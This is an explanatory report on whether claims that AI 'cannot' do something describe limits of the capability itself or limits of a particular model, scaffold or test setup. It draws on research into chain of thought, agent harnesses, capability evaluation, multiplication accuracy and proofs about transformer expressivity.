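# Limits of a capability and limits of its delivery mechanism in AI skepticism

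## Models, scaffolds and the argument from what AI cannot do

Skeptics of artificial intelligence (AI) risk often take reassurance from what AI systems cannot do. For example, if no system can make a plan and follow it, then no system can carry out a dangerous plan. A limit claim is a statement that an AI system cannot perform some function, where a function is something to be achieved, such as planning a route, by whatever method. Some limit claims mean that no system of any design could perform the function. Others are about the means of delivery, where a particular model fails, or fails when run in a particular way, but another arrangement might succeed. The same sentence can express either claim, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how AI products work, since most combine a model with a good deal of other software.

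### How a language model produces text

Most of the disputed claims concern large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network, a very large mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects the units in the next layer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, training sets the weights by adjusting them when the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, in which an "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most for the output.

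The model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(next token | all tokens so far)

The software that runs the model picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Each run is a forward pass, in which data go through every layer once, from first to last, and come out as probabilities. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) points out that producing *m* tokens takes *m* forward passes in sequence.

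The network has a fixed number of layers, which limits it to a fixed number of successive computing steps within a pass. A longer question adds parallel work but no layers, so the network has as many successive steps for completing "The capital of France is" as for producing the first digit of a long calculation. If the calculation needs more successive steps than the layers provide, a model that must answer at once has to use a shortcut or an estimate.

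A model can get around this with a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that it writes before its answer. Every token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. To work out (3 + 5) × (2 + 4) modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11, a model can write 8 × (2 + 4), then 8 × 6, then 4. Each line is easy given the line before. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, trained a three-layer transformer on expressions of this kind and varied how many of the steps it learned to write out. With a long enough chain, the model matched, and eventually beat, a model with a shorter chain that used an outside search procedure and a checker.

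The content of the extra text helps more than its length. Some researchers have tried padding the input with filler tokens, which are fixed in advance and carry no intermediate results. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that this does not help on tasks that need many successive steps, because the extra computation still takes place inside one forward pass. A chain of thought instead feeds the result of one pass into the next. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) gives an example in which the task is to follow a chain of links from a starting point. The paper proves, under stated assumptions, that no transformer of fixed depth can reliably solve this task in a single step. A transformer with only one layer can solve it by writing out the links as it goes.

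### What a scaffold adds

A bare model, one without outside tools, memory or supervising software, takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or look anything up, and it retains nothing after a call ends. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) lists how these limits affected machine learning engineering, the work of writing and improving programs that learn from data. A single chat reply cannot run the code it contains, inspect the data or react to an error message, so engineers wrote an outer program to do these things.

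An outer program of this kind is a scaffold, which many sources call a harness or wrapper. It supplies the model with prompts, memory, tools, checks or repeated calls. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) writes this system as *h*(*x*; *M*, *T*), where *x* is the task, *M* the model, *T* the tools and *h* the scaffold's code. That code determines how the system calls the model and the tools, what it stores, how it recovers from errors and when it stops.

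Suppose a courier firm wants the shortest route from its depot through twelve addresses. There are about 479 million possible orders, and a bare model that has to answer at once will probably offer a plausible guess. An agent, meaning a model that a scaffold runs in a loop so that it can act, might go about it like this:

1. The scaffold calls the model with the task and a list of available tools. A tool is an outside program that the scaffold can run on the model's behalf, such as a map service or a code interpreter.
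2. The model outputs a request for road distances, in a format that the scaffold can recognize. The scaffold queries the map service and collects the result.
3. The scaffold stores a note in a file: distances saved, best order still to be found.
4. The scaffold calls the model again, with the task, the note and the distances in the prompt. The model now writes a short search program, and the scaffold runs it. If the program crashes, the error message goes into the next call.
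5. The loop ends when the model outputs a route instead of another request, or when the scaffold reaches its limit on calls.

The model's weights stay the same throughout this loop, and its "memory" is text that the scaffold has put back into the prompt. Many agents follow some version of the loop. *SkillCore* (2026) describes ReAct, an early and influential example, as alternating written reasoning with actions.

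Scaffolds differ in how much they leave to the model. Brilliantov and colleagues compare two designs that show the range. In the first, the scaffold sends the model a description of the data, receives a complete program, runs it and, if it fails, sends back the error. In the second, the model has direct use of a working directory and a command line, and its output determines when to look at the data, run code or start debugging. The second design still has a scaffold, but a thin one that leaves most of the decisions to the model.

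The product people use is a system made up of a model, its scaffold and its tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, which is a model, from ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. When somebody says that "AI" cannot do something, it is therefore worth asking whether they tested the model or the system.

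### How training absorbs a scaffold's work

The line between model and scaffold moves over time. Through training, a later model may be able to do what an earlier one did only with outside help, a change called absorption here.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to the prompt before the model's answer. They called the model once to produce written reasoning, then again with that reasoning and a request for the final answer. One OpenAI model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set. Accuracy did not improve on commonsense questions, which depend less on working through steps. The model's weights were the same with and without the added sentence. Someone who tested the model only without it could have accurately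 reported that the model failed at most multi-step arithmetic problems.

Two years later developers began training language models to produce a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's o1 was one of these reasoning models. It was trained with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem on the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high school students, while the company's earlier GPT-4o averaged 12%. Because these are two different models, the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from any one change.

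*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is more informative because it follows one model through its training. For each question, the algorithm sampled sixteen answers, scored them by fixed rules for correctness and format, and adjusted the weights to make answers with above-average scores more likely. This stage of training used no worked examples of human reasoning. Accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while the chains of thought grew longer and began to include checking and second attempts. The prompt included an instruction to reason before answering from the start, so the instruction alone does not explain the rise.

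By the time of o1's successors, the old advice to ask models to "think step by step" had been reversed. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide for software developers, advises against asking this of reasoning models, since they do it anyway and the request can sometimes make results worse. The function, solving problems that take several steps, stayed the same. Reasoning models also still need intermediate text, and they write out their steps over many forward passes. But they no longer need the prompt, because training has put that behavior into the weights, along with a good deal of skill in using the steps.

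In one experiment, absorbing a scaffold's work took a larger model than running the scaffold did. Gai and colleagues put a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, inside a scaffold that called it 85 times per problem and combined the attempts, and it reached 43.6% on competition mathematics. They then trained the same model on records of those runs to try to teach it to do the same work in a single response, but its score levelled off near 36%. A model with 4 billion parameters (weights), rather than 1.7 billion, closed the gap.

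### The skeptical argument

With these parts in view, the argument from what AI cannot do is short:

1. To be dangerous, an AI system would need to perform some function F.
2. Current AI cannot perform F.
3. So the danger is small, or at least distant.

Skeptics differ on what F is. In *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 forum post for people who work on AI safety, F is general reasoning, meaning careful step-by-step thinking that also works in unfamiliar situations. The evidence for premise 2 was that LLMs at the time did badly at rearranging stacks of blocks, scheduling meetings and solving the visual puzzles in a test called ARC. If LLMs fundamentally lack this ability, and neither larger models nor scaffolding can make up for it, then dangerous AI is at least one major breakthrough away. The post jokes that it is hard to picture an AI system staging a coup if it cannot schedule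 a meeting with its co-conspirators. It does not endorse premise 2 but calls the question open, and a later addition says that results from an early version of o1 should move readers toward thinking that LLMs can reason generally. The post also describes the firmer position of the AI researcher François Chollet, that LLMs will never do the work of AI researchers, however large they become.

The argument depends on what "cannot" means in premise 2. A full account has to explain what it is for a model to have an ability, but even a rough notion of ability leaves two readings of "cannot". The field has no settled names for them, so this section uses "function limit" and "delivery limit".

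A function limit holds for every system, however it is built. The halting problem is an uncontroversial example from computer science. No program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. More training or better tools make no difference, because the result covers every possible program.

A delivery limit belongs to one model, one way of running it or one scaffold, and may not apply to another arrangement. "AI cannot plan a delivery route" could be true of a bare model that has to answer at once but false of the same model in the courier firm's loop. Engineers build scaffolds, also called harnesses, to work around delivery limits. A post on the engineering blog of the AI company Anthropic notes that each part of a harness reflects a belief about what the model cannot manage alone, and that better models can soon make such beliefs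 out of date.

Tests can blur the two readings, because a test always examines some particular arrangement. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) criticizes the related habit of inferring how an agent will behave from the answers its model gives when questioned directly. Inside a scaffold, the model receives much larger and more complicated input, and its output can trigger actions. The paper is about safe behavior and calls its evidence preliminary, but the same gap exists between "this model failed the test" and "AI cannot do this".

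The difference matters for safety because a software update can remove a delivery limit but not a function limit. The update may be as small as the sentence that Kojima and colleagues added to a prompt, or it may be a new tool or a new model behind the same product name. None of these needs a scientific discovery at the time, and someone who felt safe because of the old limit may not notice that it has gone. Some delivery limits are much harder to remove. If Chollet is right, the obstacle is common to all LLMs, and removing it would take a new kind of model, which could take years to develop. This is still a delivery limit, though a very wide one, because a different design might get past it. How much optimism either sort of limit can support depends partly on how much would have to change to overcome it.

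## What a claim that AI "cannot" do something asserts

The claim that language models cannot multiply large numbers leaves open how many digits make a number large, whether an answer counts if only its last few digits are wrong, and whether the model may write out its working or use a calculator. Two people who settled these questions differently could run honest tests, get opposite results and both be right.

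A claim that AI cannot do something is testable once it specifies five things. The list is this report's own synthesis, though some of the works discussed below support parts of it.

1. The function, such as finding the exact product of two numbers. "Multiply the way a person does" would not qualify, because it brings in a method.
2. The standard of success, meaning which inputs count, how accurate an answer must be and how often the system must get it right.
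3. The system, which may be a bare model or a whole system with its scaffold and tools.
4. The resources, which include time, tokens, tools and elicitation (the effort that testers put into bringing out the best a model can do).
5. The date.

The term "language models" does not identify a system precisely enough. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, point out that researchers have no agreed definition of an LLM, and their own proposed definition includes some much older programs that only count short sequences of words. The date is also worth recording because, as they note, a company that offers a model over the internet can retrain it or change its filters or hidden instructions, and a published result may then stop holding without outsiders knowing why.

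A claim that omits the system, resources or date tends to sound as if it covers every possibility for what it omits. For example, "AI cannot multiply" sounds like a function limit, even if the evidence for it comes from a single model.

### Ability and "trying"

The word "can" also needs a definition. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) begin with one that they think most researchers use without stating it: a model can do X if there are some conditions under which it does X reliably. The conditions include the prompt, the rule for picking tokens and the rest of the scaffold. The model itself is only the neural network, though they regard this boundary as largely conventional.

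Harding and Sharadin object to this definition because a model may succeed by coincidence. They imagine Kevin, who reliably tells Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He may have seen these vases before and memorized which are which, or he may be sorting them by condition in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the shabby ones. Either way, he hasn't shown that he can detect forgeries. Similarly, they cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorized a standard set of questions about cause and effect, so a high score on that set would be poor evidence of causal reasoning.

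They therefore propose a conditional analysis. A model can do X if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when it tries.

A model counts as "trying" to do X here when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. This does not require a will or an intention. One way to check is to change the input and see whether the output changes when the difference matters to X and stays the same when it doesn't. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. Now suppose the prompt had told the model to answer 57 to everything. The answer would still be correct, but it would not change with the numbers, so the model would not count as trying to add. A model can pass this test while giving wrong answers, so it can count as trying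 to do X and failing.

To evaluate a model this way, a tester sets many problems under several sets of conditions, discards answers that were not attempts, and counts successes among the rest. The result is less reliable if few attempts remain. Harding and Sharadin also accept evidence from inside the network. They treat the effect of further training as indirect evidence, because a model that needs only a little of it to show an ability probably had that ability already.

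The analysis distinguishes refusals from failures. Developers use human ratings to train chatbots to decline harmful requests, such as those for hate speech. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model tries and has little effect on whether it succeeds when it tries. Clever prompts can get around the training, and further training can easily undo it. A system can also do less than the model inside it. If a filter blocked every hateful output, the system would be unable to produce hate speech, but the model would still be able to.

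The analysis has trouble with a model that never tries. Suppose the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. Most people would say the model had lost the ability, but it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest fixing this with a requirement borrowed from work on human abilities, that some suitable action be practically available to the model. For a program that produces text, they measure availability by how probable the action is. That makes ability a matter of degree, and somebody still has to decide how improbable an action must be before "cannot" applies.

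### Performance and competence

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) use an older distinction from linguistics and psychology between performance and competence. Performance is how well a system's behavior meets some standard of success on a task. Competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while one who knows the material but panics performs badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf say that researchers readily suspect language models of something like cheating, but rarely ask whether a model that failed had the competence, like the student who panicked.

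Auxiliary oversight is the mistake of assuming that failing a test of some competence always means lacking that competence, when something else may have caused the failure. Sometimes the cause is an extra demand in the test. To find out whether models track grammar, a tester can ask which is the better sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Hu and Frank compared this method with directly measuring the probability that a model gives each sentence, and models often did better on the direct measure. Answering the question requires a model to make a judgment about grammar as well as track it.

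The same mistake can occur when comparing models with people. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at handling deeply nested sentences. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. With a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as the people or better.

A model may also have too little computation available. Millière and Rathkopf discuss chains of thought and also an experimental model by Geiping and colleagues that can repeat some of its internal processing before it outputs anything. One test sentence was about putting glow sticks in mason jars and having to get larger jars because the "____ were too big". After a few repetitions the model favored "jars", and after more it favored "glow sticks", the correct answer. In other cases, one process inside a network disrupts another. Small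 transformers trained on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, can contain a general method for the task while memorized answers still interfere with their output. Further training removes the memorized answers.

The other bias the paper describes is mechanistic chauvinism, which dismisses a competence because it works differently from ours. A network that has learned a general procedure for addition is competent at addition, even if no person adds that way. A giant table of memorized sums lacks this competence because it can't be used for new sums. Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human thought is the right yardstick because it is the only undisputed example of the competences in question. They agree that research has to start from human abilities, but object to defining a competence by its human mechanism. If a competence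 had to run on a brain, computers would lack it by definition, and no experiment could count for or against the claim that they lack it.

In the five-part form, the function in such a claim includes a method. The claim also does little to support skepticism about AI risk, because a plan can do harm even if the system that produced it does not plan as people do.

### When a scaffold supplies the competence

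A skeptic could answer that anything looks competent with enough help. An exam still tests a student who is given pen and paper, but not one who is given the answers. Similarly, a scaffold may remove an obstacle to a model's performance, or it may do the task for the model.

Millière and Rathkopf classify a failure by its cause. A system lacks the competence itself if the cause lies in the parts that produce its successes, while a cause elsewhere counts as an obstacle. They apply this to a dispute over analogies. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person at puzzles such as working out what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting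 positions in the alphabet, which models did badly without a tool such as a program that runs code.

Whether a tool removes an obstacle or supplies a missing competence depends on which specific function the claim is about. The interpreter removes an obstacle if the claim is that language models cannot draw analogies, but it would supply the missing competence if the claim were that they cannot count.

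The extreme case is a prompt that contains the answer. Harding and Sharadin's test for trying excludes this case, since a model that only copies from its prompt is not attempting the task. They also suggest treating a model and a very complex scaffold together as a new model. This report also suggests testing a much weaker model in the same scaffold. If the results barely change, the scaffold probably accounted for most of the performance.

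For a claim about a whole system, it matters little whether the competence is in the model or in a tool such as an interpreter, because the system gets the right answer either way. The distinction does matter for predicting what happens when somebody takes the model out of its scaffold and uses it for something else.

### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

On the conditional analysis, a model has an ability if its attempts reliably succeed under at least one set of conditions. To show the ability, a tester needs to find only one such set and rule out coincidence. A failure rules out only the conditions tested.

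In the 2020 essay *GPT 3*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". People were publishing examples of things OpenAI's GPT-3 supposedly could not do, and Branwen had often got it to do them with a better prompt, more examples or different settings for picking tokens. GPT-3 had scored below chance on one test of word meanings in OpenAI's own paper, and better prompting raised the score above 70%. Branwen compares this to giving an IQ test to a child, who is unlikely to get a top score by accident but can easily get a low one, for instance by disliking the psychologist.

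A single wrong answer is even weaker evidence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists causes other than inability, such as an unlucky choice of tokens, an ambiguous question, or grading software that misread the answer. Many wrong answers in a row can also mislead. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes models that learned multiplication from examples, only some of which showed the written steps. When few examples showed the steps and the software always picked the most probable token, accuracy stayed close to zero throughout training on these examples. When the software instead picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, accuracy in some runs jumped to about the share of examples that showed the steps. A tester who used only the usual setting, which picks the most probable token,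 would have missed an unreliable ability the models already had. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy under that setting from about zero to 100%.

This asymmetry can be taken too far. Branwen says the question is whether any prompt works, but nobody can try them all, so an enthusiast could defend any model forever by saying that the right prompt hasn't been found yet. The fourth part of a limit claim prevents this. For example, the claim "Model M fails at this task with these tools and 32 attempts per problem" can turn out to be true.

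*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) uses a design of this kind. It tests arithmetic in 320 combinations of model, number base, operation and number of digits. Each combination has 50 problems, with 32 attempts at each, and the study measures the share of problems that remain unsolved. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent, then the probability that it fails all *k* of them is

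(1 − *p*)^*k*

If the success rate per attempt is 10%, the chance that 32 attempts all fail is about 3%, so 32 failures are good evidence against a success rate that high. If the rate is 1%, that chance is about 72%, so the same result is very weak evidence against it.

Repeating a test only reduces the chance that a failure was bad luck. For a failure to be strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, testers should also have varied the prompts, allowed plenty of tokens and tried some further training. They should have checked that the model was attempting the task and could do an easier version in the same set-up. Knowing the cause of the failure helps most, because testers can then tell which changes would make no difference. A mathematical proof can sometimes identify the cause, within the limits of its assumptions.

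### Multiplying large numbers

The claim about multiplication had support in 2023, when researchers reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, struggled to multiply four-digit numbers without a calculator. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) gave eight leading models a harder test. The numbers had up to about fifteen significant digits, some of them after a decimal point, and the instructions forbade calculators. The table lists the five parts for three ways of multiplying, with results for OpenAI's GPT-5 in the first two columns.

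| | Direct answer | Written calculation | Calculator call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Product of two numbers | The same | The same |
| Standard | First 15 significant digits correct | The same | The same |
| System | GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting | GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting | A model and a scaffold that runs a calculator |
| Resources | About 21 tokens | About 8,700 tokens | A short request and a tool |
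| Date | 2025 | 2025 | 2025 or later |
| Result | 14.2% correct | 97.8% correct | Correct if the request is right and the tool can handle it |

Kreitner and colleagues call their results upper bounds because they could not inspect the internals of the commercial models, and so could not rule out that GPT-5 used a tool without their knowledge. Developers have since replaced these models with newer ones, so the percentages are also out of date.

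The claim was mostly true of GPT-5 when it answered directly, though even here the standard matters. The direct answers scored 30.9% on a measure that gives credit for the leading digits, which corresponds to getting roughly the first four or five digits of fifteen right. That is enough for a rough estimate but not for an exact product.

An exact product is hard to produce in one step because each digit depends on many others. In 12 × 34, the rightmost digit is 2 × 4 = 8. The next column adds 1 × 4 and 2 × 3 to get 10, which leaves 0 and carries 1. The leftmost digit is 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, or 4, so the product is 408. With two four-digit numbers, the middle column adds four products and a carry that depends on all the columns to its right.

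Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied this case in small transformers that had to answer directly. Ordinary training on problems and answers left accuracy below 1%, and going from two layers to twelve did not help. The models learned the outer digits but not the middle ones. A two-layer model reached 100% when the researchers included written steps in its training examples and removed a few at each stage until only the answer remained. Training a model to predict the running sum as well also gave perfect accuracy, without any written steps. The obstacle was how the models had learned, not the transformer design, so this is a delivery limit. Kreitner and colleagues got around it another way, by encoding each number as a single token, whereas most models split a long number into several. Even a small model could then learn to do basic arithmetic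 almost perfectly.

When the models wrote out the calculation, the claim was false of GPT-5 at this size of number but still fair for some of its rivals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 13,700 tokens per problem and got 27.8% right. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) found that even in addition, which is the last stage of long multiplication, the accuracy of every leading model tested fell as the numbers grew. Most errors came from misaligning the digits or failing to carry, which together explained 62.9% of GPT-5's errors and about nine in ten of those made by Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These errors suggest that the models were attempting addition and making mistakes, much as people do. The alignment errors were often related to how a model splits numbers into tokens, which a developer can change.

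The claim is false for numbers of almost any length if the model has a calculator. The model still has to recognize that it needs a product, copy the digits correctly and choose a method that the tool can carry out. *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When* (2025) describes a model that failed a calculation despite having a code interpreter, because its program included a division whose result was too large for the number format it used. A program written differently gave the right answer.

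## What proofs about transformers cover

A mathematical proof is stronger evidence of a limit than a failed test, because a better prompt can't overturn it. But a theorem holds only for systems that fit its definitions, which are often much narrower than the products people use. The first test for a limit claim based on a proof is therefore to check which systems the theorem covers. This test, which is original to this report, involves looking in the theorem's definitions for the five parts of a limit claim, such as whether the model may write intermediate text, whether it has tools and how long the input can be.

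### Why a forward pass is shallow

A forward pass takes one sequential step per layer, however long the text is. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token from the previous layer's lists, so the layers must run in order, but the hardware can process all the tokens within a layer at once.

Computer scientists describe calculations like this as circuits, which are networks of simple gates with wires leading from the inputs to an output. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half are. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path through it, which is how many steps have to happen one after another.

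TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed depth, whatever the input length. The number of gates may grow with the input length *n*, but no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. Deciding whether most of a million votes are "yes" is in TC0, since one majority gate can do it. Multiplying two long numbers is also in TC0, even though the small transformers that Bai and colleagues trained had great trouble learning to do it in one step.

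Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that in a single forward pass a transformer can solve only problems in TC0. They assume that the number of bits storing each number grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length, which they consider realistic. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, outline how such proofs work. One builds a small circuit for each operation inside a layer and then joins the circuits. Because the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the whole circuit is also fixed.

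The theorem suggests that one pass is not enough for many problems that ordinary computers solve easily, such as large systems of linear equations. This conclusion assumes that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Most researchers believe that P is larger, but Kolaitis and Sengupta listed the question as open in August 2026.

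Merrill and Sabharwal note that their negative results are asymptotic, meaning that they apply once inputs are large enough, so a transformer might solve small cases easily. They also note that the theorem doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output, as almost every chatbot does in normal use.

### A chain of lookups

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit that needs no unproven assumption about TC0. Their task is a form of pointer following, in which each answer says where to look next. Here is a small version with three tables:

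| Row | Table A | Table B, red | Table B, blue | Table C, red | Table C, blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A query follows the tables: start at row 2 of table A, then use blue in table B and red in table C. Row 2 of table A gives 1, row 1 of table B under blue gives 3, and row 3 of table C under red gives 2, the answer.

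The colors are meant to stop a network from working out in advance where every row leads by joining the tables in parallel. In the transformers behind chatbots, each token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the tokens in the tables can't take into account the query, which comes last. With only two colors, a network could still prepare every combination, so the theorem concerns much larger tables with many more options.

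Chen and colleagues show that a transformer with *L* layers cannot solve the task with *L* tables whenever

*H* · *d* · *p* ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*))

Here *n* is the length of the prompt and *p* is the number of bits in each stored number. *H* is the number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that gather information from other tokens, and *d* is how many numbers each head handles. The product on the left roughly measures how much information a layer can pass to one token.

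This limit is easy to get around. A small network with one more layer can solve the task, and a single-layer network can solve it by writing out its steps, as with the chain of links in the first section. For the tables above, it would write 1, then 3, then 2. In this report's terms, this is a delivery limit on networks of a certain depth that answer without writing out their steps.

The theorem also rules nothing out until the prompt is extremely long. Rearranging the formula shows that the prompt must have at least (*Hdp*)^(2^(4*L*)) tokens. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* calculates that this minimum is about 10^(10^34) tokens for Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model with 28 layers and an *Hdp* of 57,344. Even for a one-layer network of the same width, it would be about 10^76.

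### What writing out the steps adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much expressive power a transformer gains from a chain of thought of a given length. The table shows the main results for an input of length *n*. In the last row, the chain can be as long as some fixed power of *n*.

| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can solve |
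|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log *n* | Little or nothing more |
| About *n* | Anything that a finite-state machine can do, and some harder problems |
| A power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

A finite-state machine reads its input once, moving among a fixed number of states, as a vending machine does when it counts coins. To get from finite-state machines to P, Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token in the chain records one step. The transformer has no tape, but it can use the recorded movements to compute the machine's current position, find the machine's last visit there and look up what the machine wrote. A chain of *t* tokens is enough to imitate *t* steps.

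These results concern what some transformer could do with ideal weights, which training may not find. The proofs also use a slightly idealized form of attention. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large model for as many passes as the last row requires would probably be impractical. Still, the results show that the TC0 limit applies to one way of running a transformer, and that letting it write more removes the limit without changing the basic design.

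*Ceiling of a Task* proves that a fixed number of forward passes, with simple processing in between, amounts to a circuit of fixed depth. A scaffold that calls a model five times and takes a one-word answer each time therefore faces the same kind of limit as a single pass. A scaffold can escape this limit only if the number of passes grows with the problem, as it can in a loop that runs until the work is done.

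*Ceiling of a Task* also tested how much trained models depend on their chains. Erasing the chain just before the answer lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain. The models could probably copy some of the answer from the chain by that stage, since accuracy with only the first part of a chain depended on how often that part already stated the answer.

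### Serial depth in ordinary tests

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* tested whether the need for successive steps matters at ordinary prompt lengths, where the theorem of Chen and colleagues does not apply. The experiment used Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Each model answered 800 questions from four standard tests and all 164 from a fifth, once directly and once with a chain of thought. Most direct answers were limited to 32 or 64 tokens, too few to write out much working. The programming test allowed 256 because programs are longer.

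| Test | Change in accuracy with a chain of thought, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | +54 to +68 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +55 to +68 |
| MMLU (questions on 57 subjects) | +2 to +5 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 0 to +3 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | −29, +9 and +23 |

On the mathematics tests, direct answers got worse as problems needed more steps. On MATH, the largest model correctly answered 45.5% of one-step problems directly, but only 15.4% of those with seven or more steps. With a chain of thought, it scored between 82% and 89% at every step count. Step counts were estimated by counting equations. The gap between direct and chain-of-thought answers remained at 60 to 65 points on versions of the GSM8K problems with different names and numbers, so memorized answers don't explain it.

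The study predicted that a chain of thought would lower scores on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, because the extra text would add noise without helping, but scores stayed level or rose slightly. The clear loss was on HumanEval, where the smallest model scored 29 points lower, a result the study does not explain. Sorting the tests by type of computation was also hard. When a separate model classified the individual questions, its labels agreed poorly with the study's.

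The original plan described the hypotheses as predictions of the theorem, but the study withdrew that description when it became clear how long the prompts would have to be. The theorem also doesn't imply that the largest model must fail on GSM8K problems, which take two to eight steps, because the model has 64 layers, enough for several per step. The experiment measured what these models had learned to do within one pass, which different training might improve. It also couldn't separate the benefit of writing steps down from that of having more computation, since a model that writes more tokens gets both.

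### Steps inside the network

A transformer can also take more steps without writing text. In latent reasoning, the network feeds its internal numbers back into itself and repeats the processing before it produces a word. The experimental model by Geiping and colleagues that changed its answer from "jars" to "glow sticks" works this way. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) covers two versions. A looped transformer sends its results for the whole text through the same layers again. A model called Coconut uses the list of numbers from the end of one pass in place of the next token.

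To add eight numbers, a model using a chain of thought might write seven running totals, one after another. A looped network can add four pairs in the first round, two pairs of results in the second and the last pair in the third. Xu and Sato prove more generally that the length of a chain of thought grows with the total number of operations, while the number of loops grows only with the longest sequence of operations that depend on one another, provided the network is wide enough to do many operations at once.

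If standard assumptions about circuits are right, latent reasoning therefore needs far fewer rounds than a chain of thought for some problems. However, because the software can pick the tokens in a chain of thought at random, a model can sample many possibilities and estimate how many solutions a problem has, in some cases where the deterministic latent methods that Xu and Sato studied cannot.

A network that always loops the same number of times is still a circuit of fixed depth, so it stays in TC0. If the number of loops can grow with the size of the problem, the limit on a single pass no longer applies. The claim that a transformer must write out long calculations therefore applies to current designs, and relying on it would be risky. For example, people may not always be able to read a model's working.

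### Inputs of unbounded length

Some theorems cover models that write a chain of thought. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no single transformer with finite precision can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, however long its chain of thought is. Finite precision means the model stores each number with a fixed number of digits, as real computers do.

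The sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on show why. Each sum has a different answer, so the network has to tell them all apart. But attention averages over the text, so each token's share of the average shrinks as the text gets longer, and eventually it rounds to zero. Rounding also makes the codes that mark each token's position start to repeat. At some length, the network can no longer distinguish all the sums, so it must get some wrong.

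This is compatible with the result that a transformer with a long enough chain of thought can solve every problem in P, because Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision increase with the length of the input, while Qiao and colleagues keep it fixed. For any given length, there can be a transformer that handles every expression up to that length, even though no single transformer handles expressions of all lengths.

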